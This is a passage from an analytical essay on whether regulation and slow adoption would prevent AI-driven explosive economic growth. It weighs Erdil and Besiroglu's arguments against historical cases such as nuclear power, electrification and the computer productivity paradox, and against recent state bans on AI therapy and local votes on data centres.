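Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI is more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power because it offers both enormous wealth and a military advantage. Opponents of nuclear power made it expensive and rare in several countries, which suggests that societies can turn down a useful technology. But international control of nuclear weapons has not stopped new countries from acquiring them.

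On the Hear This Idea podcast, Besiroglu gave another reason to discount nuclear power as a precedent. He said that only about 5% of the world's income goes to energy, compared with 65–70% to labour, and that people don't use much more energy when it gets cheaper. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, add that countries could give up nuclear power because coal, gas and dams could replace it at a similar price, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute.

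These differences are real, but the two analogies can both apply. The United States kept its nuclear weapons and nearly stopped building nuclear power stations. A government could likewise race to develop AI for its army and laboratories while keeping it out of schools and clinics. Explosive growth depends heavily on ordinary civilian use, so nuclear power is the closer model for bans on use. The potential gains from AI are much larger than those from nuclear power, which makes a similar outcome less likely, though not implausible.

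The review's main historical evidence is Britain's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery and forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that six government departments took part. One mistake was to leave the tools used to make the machines out of the export ban, so foreigners bought those tools and built their own machines. Smugglers also took out machines and blueprints, workers left anyway, and Britain eventually repealed the laws.

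Britain's failed ban on exporting the machines is a fair warning to a country that wants to keep AI, or the chips for it, from its rivals. But it is weak evidence about rules on use within a country. Britain wanted its own mills to use the machines and profit, and the foreign buyers who defeated the ban had their own governments' approval. A state that forbids AI therapists within its borders has a different and easier task.

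Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that there is little historical evidence, because few technologies have ever seemed likely to raise output tenfold. They list as an open question whether governments have often blocked such technologies for many decades. With so few cases, the lack of a successful ban is weak evidence that a ban would fail.

### What voters and governments have done

Recent events suggest that bans on use are the easiest kind to pass. In August 2025, Illinois forbade using AI to make therapeutic decisions but let licensed professionals use it for administrative and supporting work. The stated purpose of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, is to ensure that qualified, licensed or certified professionals deliver therapy. In its announcement, IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the state also mentions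 protecting those professionals' jobs. By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots, according to Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026).

The trend is not uniform. California's governor vetoed an AI psychotherapy bill but signed a different one, AB 1979, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). The state also passed more than twenty AI laws in autumn 2026, three of which will significantly affect health care, according to the law firm Reed Smith's briefing *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

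Therapy is a tiny part of the economy, and these rules cover far less than a fifth of all tasks. But they show that legislatures sometimes restrict AI despite the promise of wealth. A legislature that protects one profession gives up very little growth, at least for now, and pleases people who care a great deal. Many such laws together could hold back the economy even if no one intended that.

Voters have also backed limits on the data centres that AI depends on, in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November 2026 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). These included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, though nine of the 41 votes were not binding. Voters worried about water, electricity, land and noise (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Ohio, which has more than 200 data centres, 71% of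 people in an October poll supported a temporary ban on building more.

A town that refuses a data centre avoids the noise and still shares in any wider benefits from AI, so the incentives that Erdil and Besiroglu describe barely apply to it. Developers can usually build somewhere else, so these refusals seem more likely to delay construction than to prevent it. But in Erdil and Besiroglu's own model, every extra year of investment lag makes the 30% threshold harder to reach.

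American national policy has been much looser. President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for evaluating the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The same newsletter reports that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. So far this fits Erdil and Besiroglu's expectation that governments would be reluctant to restrict training. The restrictions on use have come from states, and the resistance to construction has come from towns.

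### The authors' view since founding Mechanize

Since leaving Epoch in 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu have argued more forcefully that nobody can hold AI back, a view that also suits the business of their company, Mechanize. Besiroglu told the *New York Times* that the company wants a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible'*.

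In their 2025 essay for the company, which ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs there, Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. They argue that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", because inventions follow from earlier inventions and economic incentives. They point out that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time, as with the telephone and the jet engine. Besides the British case, they note that Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press and that American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

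Barnett and colleagues treat human cloning, which countries have refrained from, as an apparent exception. They argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. *Technocalvinism*, a response to the essay by Luke Drago, the co-founder of another startup, rejects this determinism and argues that societies can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others.

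Barnett and colleagues concede in their essay that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use, and deny only that humanity can give it up altogether. That concession matters for explosive growth, because a technology that arrives inevitably but slowly might never produce a year of 30% growth. They also describe the real choice as whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, which implies that a startup can bring the date forward. If it can, it is hard to see why governments could not push the date back.

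## Do electricity and computers show that adoption will be slow?

American firms bought more and more computers in the 1970s and 1980s, yet productivity growth slowed. Economists call this the productivity paradox. Its best-known statement comes from the economist Robert Solow: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Solow, *We'd better watch out*, 1987).

The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in 1990 and restated it in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), which compares the computer with the electric motor. Edison opened the first central power stations in 1881, but at the end of that decade motors supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and passed half only in the 1920s. Devine's *From Shafts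 to Wires* (1983) reports that it reached about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

In a steam-powered factory, shafts and belts carried power from a central engine, so the machines had to stand close to the shafts. A factory that only swapped the steam engine for a large electric motor kept this layout. In *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, Brynjolfsson (1993) summarises David as saying that the big gains came about twenty years later, when firms built new factories and arranged the machines in the order of the work. David links the surge in manufacturing productivity between 1919 and 1929 to giving each machine its own motor. He estimates that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as motors had around 1900, so it was too early to expect much from them.

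This history shows that the gains from a new technology can take decades to arrive, and they did not raise long-run growth even when they came. David reports that American productivity, after adjusting for the amount and quality of labour and capital, grew only slightly faster from 1929 to 1966 than from 1890 to 1929. Growth in output per hour returned to about 2% a year in the late 1990s, still below the roughly 3% of 1950–1972. In the debate with Besiroglu, Clancy pointed out that the effects of electricity, modern chemistry and computers are hard to see on a chart of American growth per person, which has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century.

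### Why the size of past gains is weak evidence

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a new technology is unlikely to cause explosive growth, and say that even cheap fusion power probably would not. But they argue that AI that can replace workers would differ from earlier technologies, which made workers more productive without adding to their number. With such AI, investment could increase the supply of labour.

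Computers also affected a much smaller part of the economy than AI could. Brynjolfsson estimated that American firms owned computer equipment worth about 10% of a year's output. If that equipment earned a 20% return, it would have added 2% to output over the roughly 30 years it took to build up. That is less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, too little to detect. Labour accounts for most of the world's income. Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that most economically useful computation still took place in human brains, so the modest effect of computers so far is unsurprising.

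Clancy was not persuaded. Machines have replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and the people who once did calculations by hand, and firms could build as many of those machines as they liked. Growth did not speed up, even though rising wages gave firms a growing incentive to automate the remaining work and they spent far more on research. Clancy's reply is good if AI takes over only part of the work, but it is much weaker against the review's assumption that AI can do nearly everything.

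None of this settles how long AI would take to raise productivity. The review's growth models leave out this delay, because they count AI workers as productive as soon as someone has paid for them. An engineer in 1900 could have been right that electricity would make factories far more productive, but expected the gains twenty years too early.

### Did the statistics miss the gains?

Erdil and Besiroglu treat the productivity paradox mainly as a measurement problem. If statisticians missed the benefits of computers, they might also miss an AI boom. The review gives two reasons to doubt the errors would be large. In rich countries, early estimates of GDP do not differ systematically from later ones that use fuller data. And a 2017 study found that counting free digital content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged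 2.5%. Later work on services such as Facebook found larger effects, but still only tenths of a percentage point.

The evidence from revisions is weaker than it looks, because it compares an agency's figures with its own later figures. If both leave out the convenience of 24-hour cash machines, they will match but both be too low. Brynjolfsson notes that cash machines can even reduce measured productivity, because people write fewer cheques. He also cites a study of finance, insurance and property in which correcting the official methods added 2.3% a year to estimated productivity between 1973 and 1987.

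Still, errors of this kind would have to be much larger to hide explosive growth. If the economy grew by 40% a year, statisticians would have to miss more than a quarter of that growth for the published figure to fall below 30%. The free content in the 2017 study amounts to about a hundredth of growth, and the review's upper figure for such goods is about a tenth. The objection therefore seems even less likely to hold than the review's rating of "unlikely" suggests, unless new products made up so much of the boom that past errors are no guide.

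Brynjolfsson's paper also contains three explanations that the review does not take up:

- Firms and their staff need time to learn how to use computers. One study found that the strongest effects on how firms were organised came after two to three years, and many executives expected to wait up to five years for a return.
- Some firms use computers to win customers from one another, for example through better marketing, which adds little to total output.
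- Managers may buy the wrong systems or fail to reorganise the work around them.

Brynjolfsson thought measurement might explain most of the paradox, so the review does not misuse the paper. But measurement errors and delays can occur together. David expected a new technology to produce goods that statisticians count badly while firms were still reorganising, so the errors would add to a real delay. The review addresses the errors but not the delay.

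### The objection missing from the list

None of the nine objections is that firms and institutions will be slow to use AI that already works. The slow automation objection is about how much computation and data AI needs to do the harder tasks. The regulation objection is about what governments forbid, and the model of investment delays is about how long it takes to build equipment. A hospital could have capable AI, permission to use it and enough chips, and still take ten years to change how its departments work. Erdil and Besiroglu come closest to this point when they discuss one-time gains in output and concede that "long delays are indeed possible".

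Rinehart (2024) makes the missing objection in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*. He expects human-level AI within his lifetime but argues that explosive growth would require "frictionless adoption", with businesses and consumers adapting at once. He notes that tractors took another 20 years to spread from the Wheat Belt to the Corn Belt, and that automatic telephone exchanges took nearly a century to replace switchboard operators.

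We can test this with the pace of electrification. Suppose AI spreads through the economy's tasks as fast as motors spread through American factories, from 5% to 78% in 30 years, and continues towards 100% along the same S-shaped curve. Suppose also that AI input is unlimited and displaced workers can change jobs freely. The review's formula for one-time gains then gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | Average growth over the 30 years | When growth passes 30% a year |
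|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7% | Never; it peaks at about 22% |
| 0.5 | 10% | After about 40 years, with 7% of tasks left to people |
| 0.7 | 18% | After about 22 years, with 46% of tasks left to people |

Electric motors' share of factory power is only roughly comparable to AI's share of tasks, but the example shows that explosive growth doesn't require frictionless adoption. At the σ of 0.7 that Erdil and Besiroglu prefer, even electricity's pace would eventually produce explosive growth. At 0.3, AI would have to spread about a third faster than motors did to produce it. The middle case depends on how far adoption goes, because growth would stop just short of 30% if adoption ended with humans still doing a tenth of the tasks. Slow adoption therefore weakens the review's case most when tasks are also poor substitutes for one another.

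### Would AI need fewer changes than a motor?

Besiroglu came closest to answering this objection in the debate with Clancy. He said that earlier machines automated small parts of production, brought modest benefits and needed many expensive changes elsewhere at the same time. AI that can do whatever a person can would take over many tasks at once, with fewer changes to how a firm works. Developers could also improve it by adding computing power, without waiting for engineers to design a new machine for each task.

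The argument for faster adoption is strong if AI can do whole jobs. Offices are already set up for workers who read messages, use software and report to a manager. A new firm could copy an existing one and fill it with AI workers, without persuading anybody to reorganise. Developers can also train a system once and run many copies, whereas every human recruit has to learn the job.

However, electric motors and personal computers could also slot into existing workplaces, and they brought little benefit when firms used them that way. Factories could use a motor to turn their old shafts, and offices could put personal computers on existing desks. David writes that many of these computers were used to imitate the terminals of older mainframes. They made letters and presentations look better but did little to change how people worked together. Brynjolfsson warned that faster computers could create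 a bottleneck at every person in the chain. An AI accountant would face the same bottleneck if it finished a report in seconds but a person took a week to sign it.

The comparison with electricity is limited because AI would replace workers, who are in limited supply. Electric motors replaced steam engines, which firms could already buy in any number. Extra AI workers could raise output through numbers alone, as in the review's argument about digital workers, even if firms redesigned nothing. But AI will probably be able to do parts of jobs before it can do whole ones, and a firm that gives AI 60% of a job must reorganise the other 40%. Until AI can do whole jobs, it would need many of the costly changes that Besiroglu associates with older machines.

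On the Hear This Idea podcast, Besiroglu accepted that industries had taken a long time to absorb personal computers, but said that AI was improving faster and that the data and infrastructure it needed were already in place. The existing infrastructure gives AI an advantage over electricity, since a firm can start using an AI system without rewiring its building. Faster improvement could speed adoption by giving firms a better product, but David argued that constant innovation also disrupts the routines through which organisations become efficient. The podcast's host suggested that the small economic effect of language models so far might be a sign of adoption lags.

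### Many small obstacles

Clancy argued that small obstacles add up, and gave a long list of examples, which he called "a billion little bottlenecks". Some jobs leave no records to learn from, so an AI system might have to learn them at the pace of a human apprentice. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress, which slows farming and medical research. New drugs need clinical trials, and buildings need planning permission. In areas such as advertising or patent disputes, rivals could use AI mostly to cancel out each other's efforts.

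Besiroglu replied that a world with a thousand times as much research effort could find ways around many of these delays. Engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of launching one, studying the explosion and trying again a year later. Better simulations and better-planned trials could make some experiments unnecessary. Clancy called these replies speculative. He added that if AI made some industries vastly more productive but demand for their products did not grow much, those products would become cheap and make up only a small share of GDP.

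The two agree that people would eventually overcome most of these obstacles, but disagree about how quickly. Besiroglu is persuasive on particular delays, especially where money can buy parallel experiments. But his argument requires solutions to arrive quickly across most of the economy, since enough slow sectors would hold back total growth, as Clancy argues. Clancy gave a 10–20% chance to a full decade of explosive growth, so he would presumably give a higher chance to a single year of it.

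### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They accept that AI could transform the economy. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a notice for a talk on the essay, gives Narayanan's view that even transformative effects "will unfold slowly", because better AI methods, useful products and widespread adoption are separate steps.

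In presentation slides, Narayanan matches each step with a different kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure what a language model can do. Experiments measure whether a product built on it, such as a code editor, helps its users. Surveys show how many people have taken it up, and economic statistics show whether organisations have adapted to it. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how soon productivity will rise.

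Narayanan also argues that slow adoption limits how fast AI can improve. Developers have already used much of what AI can learn from the internet, he says, so it must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars had to. If he is right, AI would need years of use before it could do nearly all work, which is the review's starting assumption. Part of the economic gain would come during those years, which would spread the gain over a longer period and make a year of 30% growth less likely. The strongest counterargument is that AI systems can share what they learn, so a lesson from one robot can improve every copy.

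According to survey figures in Narayanan's slides, about 40% of American adults used generative AI in its early years, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The slides give the resulting gain in labour productivity as 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made the hours in which people used it about a quarter more productive. Gains on particular tasks can be larger. Rinehart describes an experiment with 453 professionals in which ChatGPT cut the time they spent on writing tasks by 40%. The effect on the whole economy was small because people used AI for so little of their work.

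Figures like these cannot show whether AI that does nearly all work would cause explosive growth. Even if AI had fully automated those hours, the review's formula with σ at 0.5 would give a one-time gain of only 1–7%. Erdil and Besiroglu expect most of the growth to come near the end of automation, so they, like Narayanan, would expect small effects at this stage.

Data on how long firms take to hand over most of a task once AI can do it reliably and cheaply can test the adoption lag more directly. If firms take a few years for office tasks such as routine writing, Besiroglu's reply becomes more convincing, at least for work that needs no robots. If they still use AI for only a small part of such work after ten years, electricity will look like the better guide to how quickly AI will be adopted.
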